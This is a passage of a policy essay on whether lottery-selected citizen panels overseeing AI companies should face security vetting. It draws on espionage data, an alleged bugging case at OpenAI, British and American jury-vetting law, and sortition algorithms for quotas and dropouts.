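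If we nevertheless accept the sixfold difference, the ten naturalised members of a panel of 100 would account for about 40% of its espionage risk. Replacing them with native-born citizens would cut the risk by about a third. But at Nowrasteh's rates, a bar on naturalised citizens would exclude about 1.1 million loyal people for each one who would be identified as a spy during a two-year term. Even if panelists were 1,000 times as likely to spy as the public, the bar would exclude about 1,100 loyal people for each spy. Nowrasteh concludes that the danger justifies keeping out individuals who pose a threat, but not sweeping measures such as a ban on immigration from China.

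#### Spies nobody caught

Both databases omit unidentified spies. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more cases that the authorities have not made public or have not uncovered. Spies who escape detection may differ from those who are caught. Myers avoided arrest for three decades and Montes for 17 years, and a slightly more careful spy would be in neither database.

Investigators also find more spies in the groups they watch most closely. The Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue Chinese espionage, which may have raised the number of Chinese-born people it identified. Nowrasteh thinks China relies on many amateurs who know their technical fields but make mistakes that trained agents would avoid. If so, Chinese-born spies may be easier to catch than others, and part of the sixfold difference between immigrants and native-born Americans may be a difference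 in detection. Arrests could also understate the difference if professional agents from abroad are especially good at hiding.

Neither study compares spies with loyal people who had the same access, so neither can show how accurately vetting distinguishes the two. Herbig's recent group also has only 67 people, so one case changes a percentage by 1.5 points.

### The threat to AI companies

Espionage against AI companies has become a prominent concern in recent months. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a hidden recorder in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and strategy. The engineer was not authorized to use the room, but cameras had recorded him near it on several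 dates.

A former OpenAI engineer accused of secretly recording private conversations has pleaded not guilty. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the engineer faces one count, with a maximum sentence of five years, and that his trial will begin on 20 January 2027. Nobody has charged him with espionage, and OpenAI says it has no evidence that he stole customer data or source code.

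Prosecutors have described the engineer's connections to Saudi Arabia but have not based a charge on them. They say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son left the United States in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December.

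Even if a jury convicts him, the case will be weak evidence for vetting panelists. The American citizenship rule would have denied a clearance to him, but also to every other foreign engineer at the company. OpenAI's staff found the recorder about two days after it appeared, so their alertness may have prevented more damage than a background check would have.

The companies seem to think the threat is growing. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The companies have also been growing quickly, so part of the increase may reflect their size, and hiring is a better measure of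 their worry than of the number of spies they face.

AI labs take precautions that go well beyond vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes strict checks on staff, limits on access and monitoring for insider risks. OpenAI separates its private and public meeting rooms, and Meta keeps other employees out of the building where its most advanced AI team works. Anthropic told investors that people regularly apply for its jobs under false identities, a problem that a lottery largely avoids. A lottery does not protect against another risk Anthropic warned of, that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

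Panelists would be harder to protect than employees because they would live at home, all over the country, and most would never have held a sensitive job. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that people seeking secrets rarely begin by asking for them. They may meet their target at a conference or over drinks and gradually become a friend. Company security teams can teach executives to notice this and can intervene when they don't. A panel would need similar support, including at least someone members could call about a new acquaintance without embarrassment.

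### A panelist's access and an employee's

An employee can often see much more than a panelist would need. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). In the same report, OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores and that the shared code does not include its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

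A panelist could read selected documents on set days, under supervision, and go home without copies. She would not need an account on any company's systems, so her access would not let her steal source code or model weights, or tamper with a model. She might remember that a certain safeguard fails, but she would have trouble memorising a long technical record and might not know which parts a rival would value.

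A panelist with narrow access could probably do much less harm than an engineer. Suppose that 3,000 employees can see a company's secrets and that a panelist could do a tenth as much damage as one of them. If panelists and employees were equally likely to leak, adding 100 panelists would raise the company's expected loss by about 0.3%. If panelists were ten times as likely to leak, it would rise by about 3%. These numbers are invented, but a panel with narrow access would probably add little to the risk the company already runs.

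Panelists pose more risk relative to employees if the panel oversees several companies. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally see the weaknesses in each other's safeguards, but a panelist who compared the two companies might see both. A foreign intelligence service could then learn more from her than from any one employee. She would also have less to lose by leaking than an engineer with a lucrative career, because she would risk only a modest allowance and a seat she would soon give up anyway. Criminal penalties could narrow that gap.

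The number of people who know sensitive information would also keep growing. A panel that replaced its 100 members every two years would have 500 past and present members after ten years, and the organisers would have little contact with most of them. Much of what they remembered would lose its value as companies fixed weaknesses and retired old models. But a method for making a pathogen would remain dangerous, which is a good reason not to show it even to vetted panelists.

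## How British and American courts treat jurors who see secrets

Courts in the United States and Britain show government secrets to jurors chosen at random. American courts do not vet jurors for this purpose, and Britain allows a limited check of official records in a few kinds of case. The argument's second premise, that people who see model secrets must pass security vetting, is therefore too strong. But courts also control what jurors learn and how long they serve, which would be harder to do with an AI panel.

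### The American rule

In 1980 Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act, which sets out how federal courts handle secrets in criminal trials. It required the Chief Justice to write security rules for the courts. *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan, 2013), a pocket guide for judges, reprints the current rules, in force since January 2011. The rules explicitly do not "require an investigation or security clearance of the members of a jury", and the same paragraph protects jurors' access to any classified information that becomes evidence. The only precaution in that paragraph is that the judge should consider warning jurors not to disclose what they have learned.

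Most other people who handle the evidence do need a clearance. The rules require one for law clerks, court reporters and magistrate judges, and officials decide whether to grant it by the executive branch's usual standards. Defence lawyers generally need one too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), and courts have replaced lawyers who could not get one. Some courts have kept classified evidence from defendants who lacked a clearance. Like jurors, federal judges appointed by the president are exempt.

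American law thus tends to vet people who assist with a decision and exempt those who make it. SEAD 4's exemption for members of Congress fits this pattern. A panelist who votes on whether a company may release a model resembles a juror more than a law clerk, so a legislature that wanted to exempt panelists would have a precedent. The precedent is imperfect because voters choose members of Congress and the Senate confirms judges. Jurors pass no such test, although lawyers and the judge usually question them in open court before trial.

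The only reason the rules give for exempting jurors from clearance is to avoid interfering with the jury's work. A stronger reason is that the executive branch both prosecutes the defendant and grants clearances, so a clearance requirement would let one side in the trial decide who could serve on the jury. Clearing jurors would also take too long. The Spanish-born professor waited almost three years for his clearance, and a court could hardly keep a defendant waiting while 12 jurors went through the same process.

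### What the jury gets to see

The court may remove much of a secret before the jury sees it. The government can ask the judge to let it delete parts of a document, summarise it, or admit the fact it would prove. The substitute must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. Reagan describes a case in which a defendant wanted to show that Israeli secret police had tortured him into confessing. The American government admitted that the officers had permission to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles, instead of putting certain classified evidence before the jury.

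Sometimes jurors see or hear the secret while the public does not. In one espionage trial, the court played secret recordings to them through headphones. Under a procedure called the silent witness rule, jurors read a classified document while the witness discusses it in code, using terms such as "country A" or "person X". A judge in a later case refused to let prosecutors use this procedure extensively, because it would have weakened the defence and the defendant's right to a public trial.

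The government can also give up a case to protect a secret. If the court finds that a fair trial requires disclosing the secret and the government still refuses, the judge will ordinarily dismiss the charges. Jurors therefore see a secret only if the government would rather risk disclosing it than lose the case. An AI panel with the power to demand a company's test records would not let the company refuse. If companies could refuse, they could keep their worst results from the panel, though a rule that treated withheld records as grounds for refusing a deployment would discourage this.

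At least one American court has held that the large amount of classified material in a case made a jury trial inappropriate. A federal appeals court reached that decision in *Loral v. McDonnell Douglas*, a 1977 civil case between two companies. The decision came before the 1980 Act, which covers only criminal cases. But a standing AI panel would also read a lot of secret material, and there would be no defendant whose constitutional right to a jury had to be weighed against the security risk.

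### Britain's authorised checks

Officials in England and Wales check every juror's criminal record, because some convictions disqualify a person from serving. The Attorney General's *Jury vetting* (2012) allows a deeper search, called an authorised jury check, in two kinds of case. The first is a national security case in which the court will probably hear some evidence in private. The second is a security or terrorism case in which a juror's extreme beliefs could prevent a fair trial.

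The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, must first conclude that a check is necessary and proportionate. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, then decides personally whether to allow it. Officials may search the records of the police and the Security Service (MI5), but they may not interview a juror's neighbours or ask for her bank statements. The only wider inquiries allowed are those to confirm the identity of someone about whom the records have raised serious doubts.

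An entry in the records does not by itself exclude a juror. The prosecution can make a juror "stand by", which sets her aside without a stated reason. To do this after an authorised check, it again needs the Attorney General's personal approval. The information must give "strong reason for believing" that she might be a security risk, might give in to an improper approach, or might let her beliefs influence the verdict.

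Under this test, a British juror keeps her place unless the government has a strong reason to remove her, whereas an American adjudicator resolves doubts against the applicant. The nurse from Chengdu would probably fail an American clearance because of her parents, but she would probably keep her seat on a British jury unless the police or MI5 already had something worrying on file about her. The mother's hospital debt would not normally come up in the British check. However, the check finds only people the authorities already know about, so a foreign agent with a clean file would pass.

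Few people seem to lose their places this way. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, records the results of checks since August 1980. The Director of Public Prosecutions had sent the Attorney General five reports on a total of ten jurors. The prosecution had challenged three of them and the defence one. If each check covered about 93 people, as one did in 1979, the ten made up about 2% of those checked. That is well below the 5 to 12% that individual adjudication might remove from an American panel. However, the number of people in each check is a guess, and some of the ten may never have reached the stage where they could be challenged.

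### How the checks became public

Britain vetted some juries for years before most people knew about it. The government wrote guidelines for this vetting in 1975 but did not publish them until October 1978, during the trial of Crispin Aubrey, John Berry and Duncan Campbell. Aubrey and Campbell were journalists, and Berry had worked in signals intelligence. They had met at Berry's flat to talk about the work of GCHQ, the government's electronic eavesdropping agency, and prosecutors charged them under the Official Secrets Act.

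The Attorney General had to admit that the authorities had secretly vetted the jury, according to the University of Warwick's *The ABC Trial*. But the foreman turned out to be a former soldier in the SAS, an army special forces regiment. The court discharged the jury and started again with new jurors and a new judge, who threw out the most serious charges as "oppressive". The foreman could have ended up on the jury without anyone planting him, because vetters who look for people likely to betray the state have no reason to object to a man who has fought for it, even if the defendants have good reason to.

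In Hansard (1979), an MP said the publication of the guidelines had been "wrung out of an unwilling Establishment". But when another MP asked how many jurors the checks had ruled out, the Attorney General replied that he had no record of the number for the 25 cases so far, according to Hansard (1978). Without that number, nobody outside the prosecution could tell whether it was using the checks sparingly or to get the juries it wanted.

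The next leak, published by the Guardian in September 1979, gave details from police checks on 93 potential jurors in the "Persons Unknown" case, in which six people faced charges of conspiracy to rob and possessing arms. Police had records on 19 of the 93. Eight had convictions, at least four of them old enough to be legally spent. Another five were recorded as crime victims, and police had listed four people without convictions as "associates" of criminals. One had complained about the police, and one lived at an address officers believed was a squat. The judge discharged all the potential jurors and ordered police to vet a new group.

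About 20% of these people were on police files, but only 9% had a conviction. A panel that excluded everyone known to the police would exclude people who had only reported a burglary. It would also exclude people who had complained about an officer, and they might be good at noticing when an institution plays down its mistakes. The results in the newspaper did not include files from Special Branch, the police units that dealt with subversion and terrorism, because the prosecution had never given those files to the defence.

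### Mason, the 1980 limits and McCann

Judges disagreed about whether jury vetting was proper. In *Regina v Sheffield Crown Court ex parte Brownlow* (1980), two police officers accused of assault had asked for information about jurors' criminal convictions. Lord Denning argued that 12 people picked at random were likely to be a cross-section of the public, and that the parties "must take them as they come". Lord Justice Brandon doubted that either side should vet a jury, but added that if the prosecution could do so in some cases, it seemed unfair to forbid the defence from ever doing so.

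Later that year, in *R v Mason*, the Court of Appeal approved police checks of jurors' criminal records. The Attorney General, Sir Michael Havers, told Parliament that the police could not search the records merely to learn about a juror's past (Hansard, 1980). But he said that if they found a lesser conviction while looking for disqualified people, the prosecution could use it to challenge that juror. One MP objected that Parliament had decided which convictions should disqualify someone, and that the ruling let prosecutors add others.

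In August 1980, Havers tightened the rules for the deeper checks by requiring his personal authority for searches of Special Branch records. He also ended checks in cases that merely involved strong political motives, leaving only terrorism cases and national security cases with evidence heard in private. Most of the earlier checks would not have qualified under these rules. Hansard's *Jury vetting* lists 18 checks between January 1977 and March 1980. Hansard (1980) records checks in only one national security case and two terrorism cases over a slightly longer period. In the first year or so under the new rules, Havers received two applications and granted both. Hansard (1981) records that both concerned terrorism.

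However, when the Lord Chancellor presented the guidelines to the House of Lords, he conceded that they had "no legal force at all", according to Hansard (1980). A later Attorney General could have loosened them without a vote in Parliament. The Lord Chancellor's predecessor complained that the government had consulted only its own departments. Ordinary checks of criminal records, which Havers did not control, became much more common, rising from 1,152 in 1988 to 4,146 in 1990 according to Statewatch's *Jury vetting*. Officials now check every juror automatically.

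The Court of Appeal ruled on authorised checks in *McCann*. The defendants were alleged members of the Irish Republican Army whom police had found near the home of the Northern Ireland Secretary. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Jury Vetting*, the court held that the vetting was constitutional and that the Attorney General had properly used his power to set jurors aside. The defendants won their appeal on another ground. *Regina v McCann and Others* records the court's view that a fair trial had become impossible because the Northern Ireland Secretary and Lord Denning had equated a defendant's silence with guilt in broadcast interviews during the closing speeches.

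The case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI oversight. One minister was linked to the alleged crime, and another minister in the same government approved the search of jurors' files and decided whom to remove. The court found nothing improper in how he did it, but the defendants could not see the files, so they had to trust that he had kept the government's interest in the verdict out of his decisions.

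### How removing people can shape a decision

A vetter who can only exclude people can still influence a decision. Suppose half the public would approve the release of a model, and a panel of 101 people votes by simple majority. Without vetting, the panel has a 50% chance of approving the release. If a vetter excludes 5% of the public, all of them opponents, support among the rest rises to 52.6% and the chance of approval rises to about 70%. If the vetter excludes 10% in the same way, the chance rises to about 87%.

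Honest vetting has a much weaker effect. If it excluded 5% of the public, and those people were 20 percentage points less likely than the rest to approve the release, support would rise by one point and the chance of approval would rise to about 58%. Outsiders would find it hard to tell honest vetting from abuse, since both exclude the same number of people and individual adjudication might exclude that many anyway. Publishing the refusal rate would therefore not be enough to reveal abuse. An auditor would have to see whom the vetter refused and why.

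The vetter would need to know something about people's opinions, but could find this out easily. Special Branch kept files on political activity, and a company could search for a panelist's name on social media. The company could also use a weak but genuine security concern as a pretext. In *Katsuno v The Queen* (1999), an Australian heroin case, the prosecutor used a confidential police list to remove a potential juror whose record consisted of a 1971 conviction for shopbreaking and theft and a 1976 trespass case. The trial judge refused to give the defence the list or to stop the prosecution from using it. The High Court of Australia found that the police had acted unlawfully in passing the information to prosecutors, but it upheld the defendant's conviction.

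A vetter's files can give one side an advantage even if the vetter removes nobody. British defence lawyers lack access to the information that prosecutors have about jurors. They can ask for help, but both the request and the results go through the Director of Public Prosecutions. In 1980, one MP suggested that an independent judge should handle such requests. Parliament increased the prosecution's advantage in 1988, when it abolished the defence's right to remove jurors without giving a reason but kept the prosecution's. However, the guidelines apply the normal disclosure rules to whatever a check reveals, and in the 1985 figures the defence challenged one juror because of information it had received.

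When a company asks an AI panel to approve a model's release, a safety agency or a group of critics might oppose the request. If the company alone had read the panelists' files, it would know which of them had a relative with a rare disease and which had lost a job to automation, and it could choose its examples accordingly, while its opponents would not have this information.

### The juror whom nobody could explain

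Excluding someone from a jury may also damage their reputation. In what Hansard calls "the anarchists' trial", the prosecution set aside an eminent chartered accountant. The press reported it, he appeared on television, and people drew their own conclusions. Havers later told Parliament that the accountant's name and Lord Mountbatten's were on a document found in the defendant's possession, which might have been a terrorist's list of targets. The accountant could not serve because he was possibly an intended victim, but officials could not tell anyone this without prejudicing the trial.

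Havers assured MPs that nothing was known against the man, but few people would have a government minister clear their name in Parliament. A panelist might tell her employer that she has been chosen for a national body and needs time off, then have to explain why she is not going. An American applicant who is denied a security clearance learns the reasons and can contest them. The British procedure spares a juror that long process but gives her no reasons to contest, because the prosecution does not have to explain its decision.

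### The government's case for checks

The British government defends vetting by citing two dangers. A juror might misuse evidence heard in private, willingly or under pressure. Or her beliefs might be so extreme that she could not assess the facts fairly and might put improper pressure on the other jurors. Havers gave the example of a terrorism case where one potential juror was the mistress of Michael X, an activist who had been hanged in the West Indies the week before. Most people would agree that she should not have served.

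Critics in Parliament replied that majority verdicts already protect a trial from one unreasonable juror. English juries can convict or acquit by ten votes to two. This argument is even stronger for a panel of 100, where one extremist has 1% of the votes, though she could still dominate a small discussion group. But majority voting does not prevent leaks, because one panelist can sell a document even if the other 99 are discreet. A large panel therefore needs protection from disclosure more than from extreme opinions.

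Vetting for loyalty and vetting for opinion are therefore easier to separate on a panel than on a jury, and a panel could do without the second. The British government tried to separate the two for juries in 1985, when the Attorney General told MPs that prosecutors could not challenge a juror merely for belonging to a particular party, to the National Council for Civil Liberties or to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Under an equivalent rule for an AI panel, nobody could lose a seat for belonging to a group that wants to halt AI development, or for having signed its petition. The rule would not protect someone who had threatened to attack a data centre.

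### When the vetter is the one being overseen

In a criminal trial, the government is a party, but the defendant is the one who could go to prison. An AI company that vetted the panel overseeing it would be more like a defendant who picks his own jury. The company would have good reasons to ask for this power, since the secrets are its property, a leak would hurt it first, and it already investigates its staff. It might call vetting a condition of access rather than a right to choose panelists, but the result would be much the same, because panelists need to see the records to do their job.

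This could bias the panel even if the company were honest. Its security staff would worry about people who had worked for a competitor, published complaints about the company or joined a protest outside its offices. They would worry less about a panelist who owned its shares or whose daughter worked there. Like the vetters who saw no problem with an SAS veteran, they would look for disloyalty to their own institution and tend to miss excessive loyalty, so they would remove some of the company's critics from the panel but keep its supporters.

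A government is usually better suited than a company to vet panelists. It has written standards, an appeals process, and ministers who must answer to a legislature, and it might be the only body with access to intelligence files. But it is not neutral if it buys AI for its armed forces, hopes that AI companies will make the country richer, or fears falling behind a rival. It could then see a panelist who wants to slow AI development as a danger to national security, even though the lottery was meant to include people with that view.

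Answering to a legislature is not always much of a safeguard either. British ministers kept the guidelines secret for three years, and at first had no count of the jurors they set aside. According to Hansard's *Juries*, the Attorney General also refused to give details that might identify the cases. He may have had good reasons, but MPs could not check them. During the 1980 debate, an MP warned that it would be a "constitutional outrage" if jurors came to feel that officials had selected them as "placemen". Panel members who suspected the same might doubt their panel's conclusions, and the public would have little reason to accept them.

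This problem does not arise if nobody vets the panel, which is the main attraction of the American rule. The British rule reduces it by limiting the vetter to a few existing records and setting a high standard for removing someone. Letting a body with no stake in AI decide whom to remove would address the problem more directly.

### Where a panel differs from a jury

A jury serves for only one case, though that can take months. The Legal Action Group's *A bulwark against injustice or too easily swayed* describes a terrorism trial at the Old Bailey that lasted seven. Frazier's council members would serve for two years, which would give a foreign intelligence service much longer to recruit one of them than it has with most jurors. The foreman in the Old Bailey trial later co-wrote a book about it because the government had rearrested men whom the jury had acquitted. He is not accused of revealing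 any secret, but a panelist who felt that a company had ignored her findings might also want to tell the public.

Trial evidence also differs from what an AI panel would read. It usually concerns something that has already happened, and the court admits only what bears on the charge, though some of it is still very sensitive. In the 1980s, a London jury tried seven people accused of passing secrets from a listening post on Cyprus to the Soviet Union, and acquitted all of them, according to Time's *Britain Thrown Out*. A panel that reviewed each new model would read about weaknesses in products that millions of people were using at the time, possibly from several companies.

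Jury service is also compulsory, so vetting cannot change who turns up. People can refuse to join a citizen panel, and someone with an old secret might do so under the British rules, which let the authorities use what a check reveals to prevent crime or as evidence in a later prosecution.

The jury is therefore a good model for only some panels. A panel that met for a month to decide whether a company had broken a rule when it released a particular model would be much like a jury. It could read a fixed set of records, with the dangerous details removed, and then disband, so the American practice would be a fair argument for not vetting its members. That argument would be much weaker for a standing panel that read about unrepaired safeguards for two years. The court in *Loral* was unwilling to put a large amount of classified material before a jury even for a single case.

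## What quotas, extra invitations and substitutes can repair

If a government insists on vetting everyone who joins a standing panel, the organisers still decide how to fill the seats left empty. They already use quotas, extra invitations and substitutes because most people ignore their invitations and those who accept are not typical of the public. These methods can also keep a vetted panel's demographic makeup close to the public's. They are less effective at keeping its opinions representative, and they do not help people who cannot pass vetting.

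### Meeting quotas while keeping chances nearly equal

Suppose four graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of two, and the quotas require one of each. Each graduate has a 25% chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 50% chance. No lottery can meet these quotas and give all six people the same chance. A real panel has quotas for several traits at once, and many different lotteries can meet them, some of which make volunteers' chances much more unequal than necessary.

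Older computer programs picked panelists one at a time, at random, from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested a widely used program of this kind, Legacy, on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The largest had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%, but at least one volunteer's chance was 0.03% or lower.

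Their own program, Leximin, chooses between whole panels. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates how likely each should be to give the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection the best possible chance. It then looks for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal, adds it to the list, and repeats this until no further panel helps. Finally, it draws one panel from the list using the calculated probabilities. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what each volunteer would have had if all chances were equal.

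Leximin's list contains only a tiny fraction of the valid panels, so some kinds of panel can never come up. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes an alternative, MaxEntropy, which gives every valid panel the same chance. In principle, organisers could do this by drawing 100 volunteers at random and redrawing until the panel met every quota. That would take far too long, so the program uses a faster method of counting valid panels. It drew a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies. The eight assemblies where it failed all had quotas on at least eight traits.

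De Azevedo and Gölz also removed the quotas for one trait at a time and checked how often the resulting panels still met them. For many traits, no panel on Leximin's list did. MaxEntropy did better, which could help with a trait that organisers would rather not ask about, such as an old conviction. But it makes individual chances less equal. In the 47 assemblies used for the comparison, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8.0% under Leximin. A second version, FairMaxEntropy, is designed to keep chances as equal as Leximin does while spreading the draw over many more panels, but it finished in time for only 48 of the 86 assemblies.

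### How many more invitations vetting requires

Vetting adds one more stage at which organisers lose people. The number of invitations that must reach a group is:

invitations = seats ÷ (response rate × pass rate)

Suppose a panel of 100 has 14 seats for a group that often fails vetting and 86 for everyone else. The pass rates here are invented.

| Group | Seats | Response rate | Pass rate | Invitations with vetting | Invitations without vetting |
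|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often refused | 14 | 3% | 50% | 933 | 467 |
| Everyone else | 86 | 3% | 90% | 3,185 | 2,867 |

Vetting would add fewer than 800 letters if organisers could address them by group. Usually they can't, because an address list does not record who has debts or relatives abroad. If the first group is 14% of the public, a random mailing has to reach 6,667 people before 933 of them belong to it, compared with 3,333 people without vetting. When everyone responds at the same rate, the size of a random mailing depends on the group with the lowest pass rate, however small that group is:

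random mailing = panel size ÷ (response rate × lowest pass rate)

The European assemblies described earlier sent about 13,000 invitations on average. For a panel of 100, that would be enough for any group with a pass rate above about 26%. A group with a 10% pass rate would need 33,000 invitations, and one with a 1% pass rate 333,000.

These figures are averages, so organisers would want a margin. After 933 invitations, the first group would have fewer than 14 cleared volunteers almost half the time. To be 95% sure of filling its seats, organisers would have to reach about 1,380 of its members, or send almost 10,000 letters at random. Quotas for age, sex and region would raise the number.

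The random mailing of 6,667 also gives volunteers from both groups the same average chance of a seat, 50%. About 28 members of the first group volunteer, 14 pass vetting, and all 14 get seats. About 172 other people volunteer, 155 pass, and 86 get seats. But the first group's average combines 14 people who are certain of a seat with 14 who have no chance of one.

### What a filled quota can hide

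The people who pass may also hold different opinions from the people they replace. Suppose a group has two parts:

| Part of the group | Share of the group | Pass rate | Support for a measure | Share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| Second part | 40% | 30% | 30% | 18% |

Support is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%, in the whole group, but about 63% among those who pass. The organisers fill every seat reserved for the group, so checking the panel's composition against the census won't reveal this difference. More invitations don't help, because they bring in more people from both parts in the same proportions.

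If this group had 14 seats out of 100, the measure would gain a little over one vote, which is less than chance alone usually adds or removes. If the same thing happened in every group on the panel, the measure would gain almost nine votes.

Among Chinese-born citizens, for example, those most likely to pass vetting are the ones whose parents have died or moved to the United States. A quota for Chinese-born panelists might therefore produce people with few remaining ties to China and still leave out a nurse who calls her parents in Chengdu every Sunday. On a question about competition between the two countries, those ties could matter more than birthplace.

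Statisticians usually correct this sort of bias by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to panels in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. They estimate each volunteer's probability of joining the pool, then make the volunteer's chance of being drawn from it inversely proportional to that probability. Someone from a group that rarely volunteers gets a better chance in the final draw, which makes everyone's chance nearly equal over the whole process.

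Organisers could account for vetting by giving each cleared volunteer a weight of 1 ÷ (response rate × pass rate). With a 3% response rate, that weight would be about 37 in the first part of the group, where 90% pass, and about 111 in the second, where 30% pass. The second part would get back its 40% of the group's seats, and expected support would return to 54%. Organisers would need to know which part each volunteer belongs to, and the method assumes that people in the second part who pass think like those who fail. Because the lowest pass rate is now 30%, the random mailing would also have to grow to about 11,100.

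As the pass rate falls toward zero, the weight grows without limit, and at zero the calculation requires dividing by zero. The method of Flanigan and colleagues therefore assumes that everyone has some chance of joining the pool. Weighting cannot restore people who never pass, because they are not in the pool to be weighted.

A categorical bar creates this problem for everyone with the barred trait, and individual adjudication can create it too, though less visibly. A 20% pass rate among Chinese-born citizens may include some people who would pass every time and others, like the nurse, who might fail every time. Weighting those who would pass more heavily gives the group its seats but leaves the nurse's chance at zero.

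### Quotas on the traits that vetting looks for

Organisers could set quotas for the traits that vetting screens for. To match the public, a panel of 100 might have to include six to eight people with felony convictions and at least 20 with a debt in collections. If the vetting rules barred everyone with a conviction, the selection program would fail because no panel could meet the quota. The government would then at least have to choose openly between the bar and the quota.

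Under individual adjudication, the quotas could keep people on the panel who know what it is like to have a criminal record or deal with a debt collector, but they would not remove the skew within each group. The panelists with debts would mostly be people who had negotiated a payment plan, like the mother who pays her hospital bill in instalments. Organisers would have lost those too overwhelmed to open the letters.

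Organisers could add a separate quota for people who have no payment plan, but they cannot keep dividing groups like this. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, point out that six traits with three possible values each produce more than 700 combinations, far more than a panel has seats. Each new quota also reduces the number of valid panels and tends to make people's chances of selection less equal.

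Volunteers might also object to having to tell the organisers about a conviction or a debt before they knew whether they had a seat, and some would rather withdraw.

The benefit depends partly on whether the public would notice the missing people. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes two British surveys in which people repeatedly chose which of two imaginary panelists would represent them better. The panelists differed in gender, age, ethnicity, disability, education, region and type of area, and in some tasks also in party or concern about climate change. The surveys did not include debts, convictions or foreign relatives, so they do not establish whether people would trust a panel less if it had nobody with a criminal record.

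### Treating failed vetting as a predictable dropout

Panels also lose people for ordinary reasons, such as illness or cancelled childcare. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates in three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often. Organisers often keep alternates ready, and some choose a whole second panel with the same quotas as the first.

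A full second panel is a poor way to prepare for failed vetting. At the pass rates used above, a panel of 100 would lose an average of seven of the 14 members from the often-refused group and between eight and nine of the other 86. A second panel of 100 would supply about seven cleared people from the often-refused group, just enough on average, and 77 from everyone else, about nine times as many as needed. Organisers could do about as well with 24 alternates, 14 from the often-refused group and ten from everyone else.

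Assos and colleagues' program makes this sort of calculation for many traits at once. It uses data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each panelist is to drop out. It then simulates 300 sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas.

They tested the program on the three American assemblies. No method was always best when they used the actual dropouts. The simpler methods generally did worst, but in two of the three assemblies the program did better when it assumed that everyone was equally likely to drop out than when it used the estimates. One of those two had only one dropout, so its result is weak evidence. In simulations designed so that the estimates were correct, having half as many alternates as panelists worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool after seeing who had left. With the program, organisers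 would probably need many fewer alternates, but only if they can predict dropouts fairly well.

Nobody has the data to make such predictions for vetting yet. Assos and colleagues found that their program can still help when its estimates are far off. In two of the assemblies, using the estimates was better than ignoring them until they were off by up to about 40 or 60 percentage points. But these errors were random and differed from person to person, so they partly cancelled out. An organiser who underestimated how often adjudicators refuse people with relatives in Russia would make the same mistake about all of them.

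*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) deals with unreliable dropout estimates by planning for the worst case. The organiser sets a margin of error for the estimates, and the program picks a panel that should stay close to its quotas even under the most damaging dropouts within that margin. The theory also covers people who drop out for a shared reason. This would suit vetting, because one change in policy toward a country could disqualify several panelists at once.

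However, the full method was impractical to run, so the tests on six Australian assemblies assumed that people drop out independently. In five of the six, this simplified method brought the average panel size after dropouts closer to the target than an adapted version of Assos and colleagues' method did. But it could still leave almost 63 people on a panel meant to have 49. Preparing for larger errors than occurred usually did more harm than preparing for smaller ones.

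Gambhir and colleagues also compared a lottery that kept volunteers' chances of selection almost equal with one that let them range from zero to certainty. The second reduced the worst quota violation by 30 to 80% of that quota's upper limit, or three to eight people for a quota with a limit of ten. In all six assemblies, the adapted version of the earlier method guaranteed some volunteers a seat and gave others no chance.

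Neither model includes vetting, which could make this inequality worse. Assos and colleagues warn that choosing alternates without a lottery may favour groups that are less likely to drop out. If an organiser gave the program pass rates and set it to allow for alternates who fail vetting, it would tend to choose people who are easy to clear. The panel would still meet its quotas, but people with foreign relatives or complicated finances would gradually disappear from every group.

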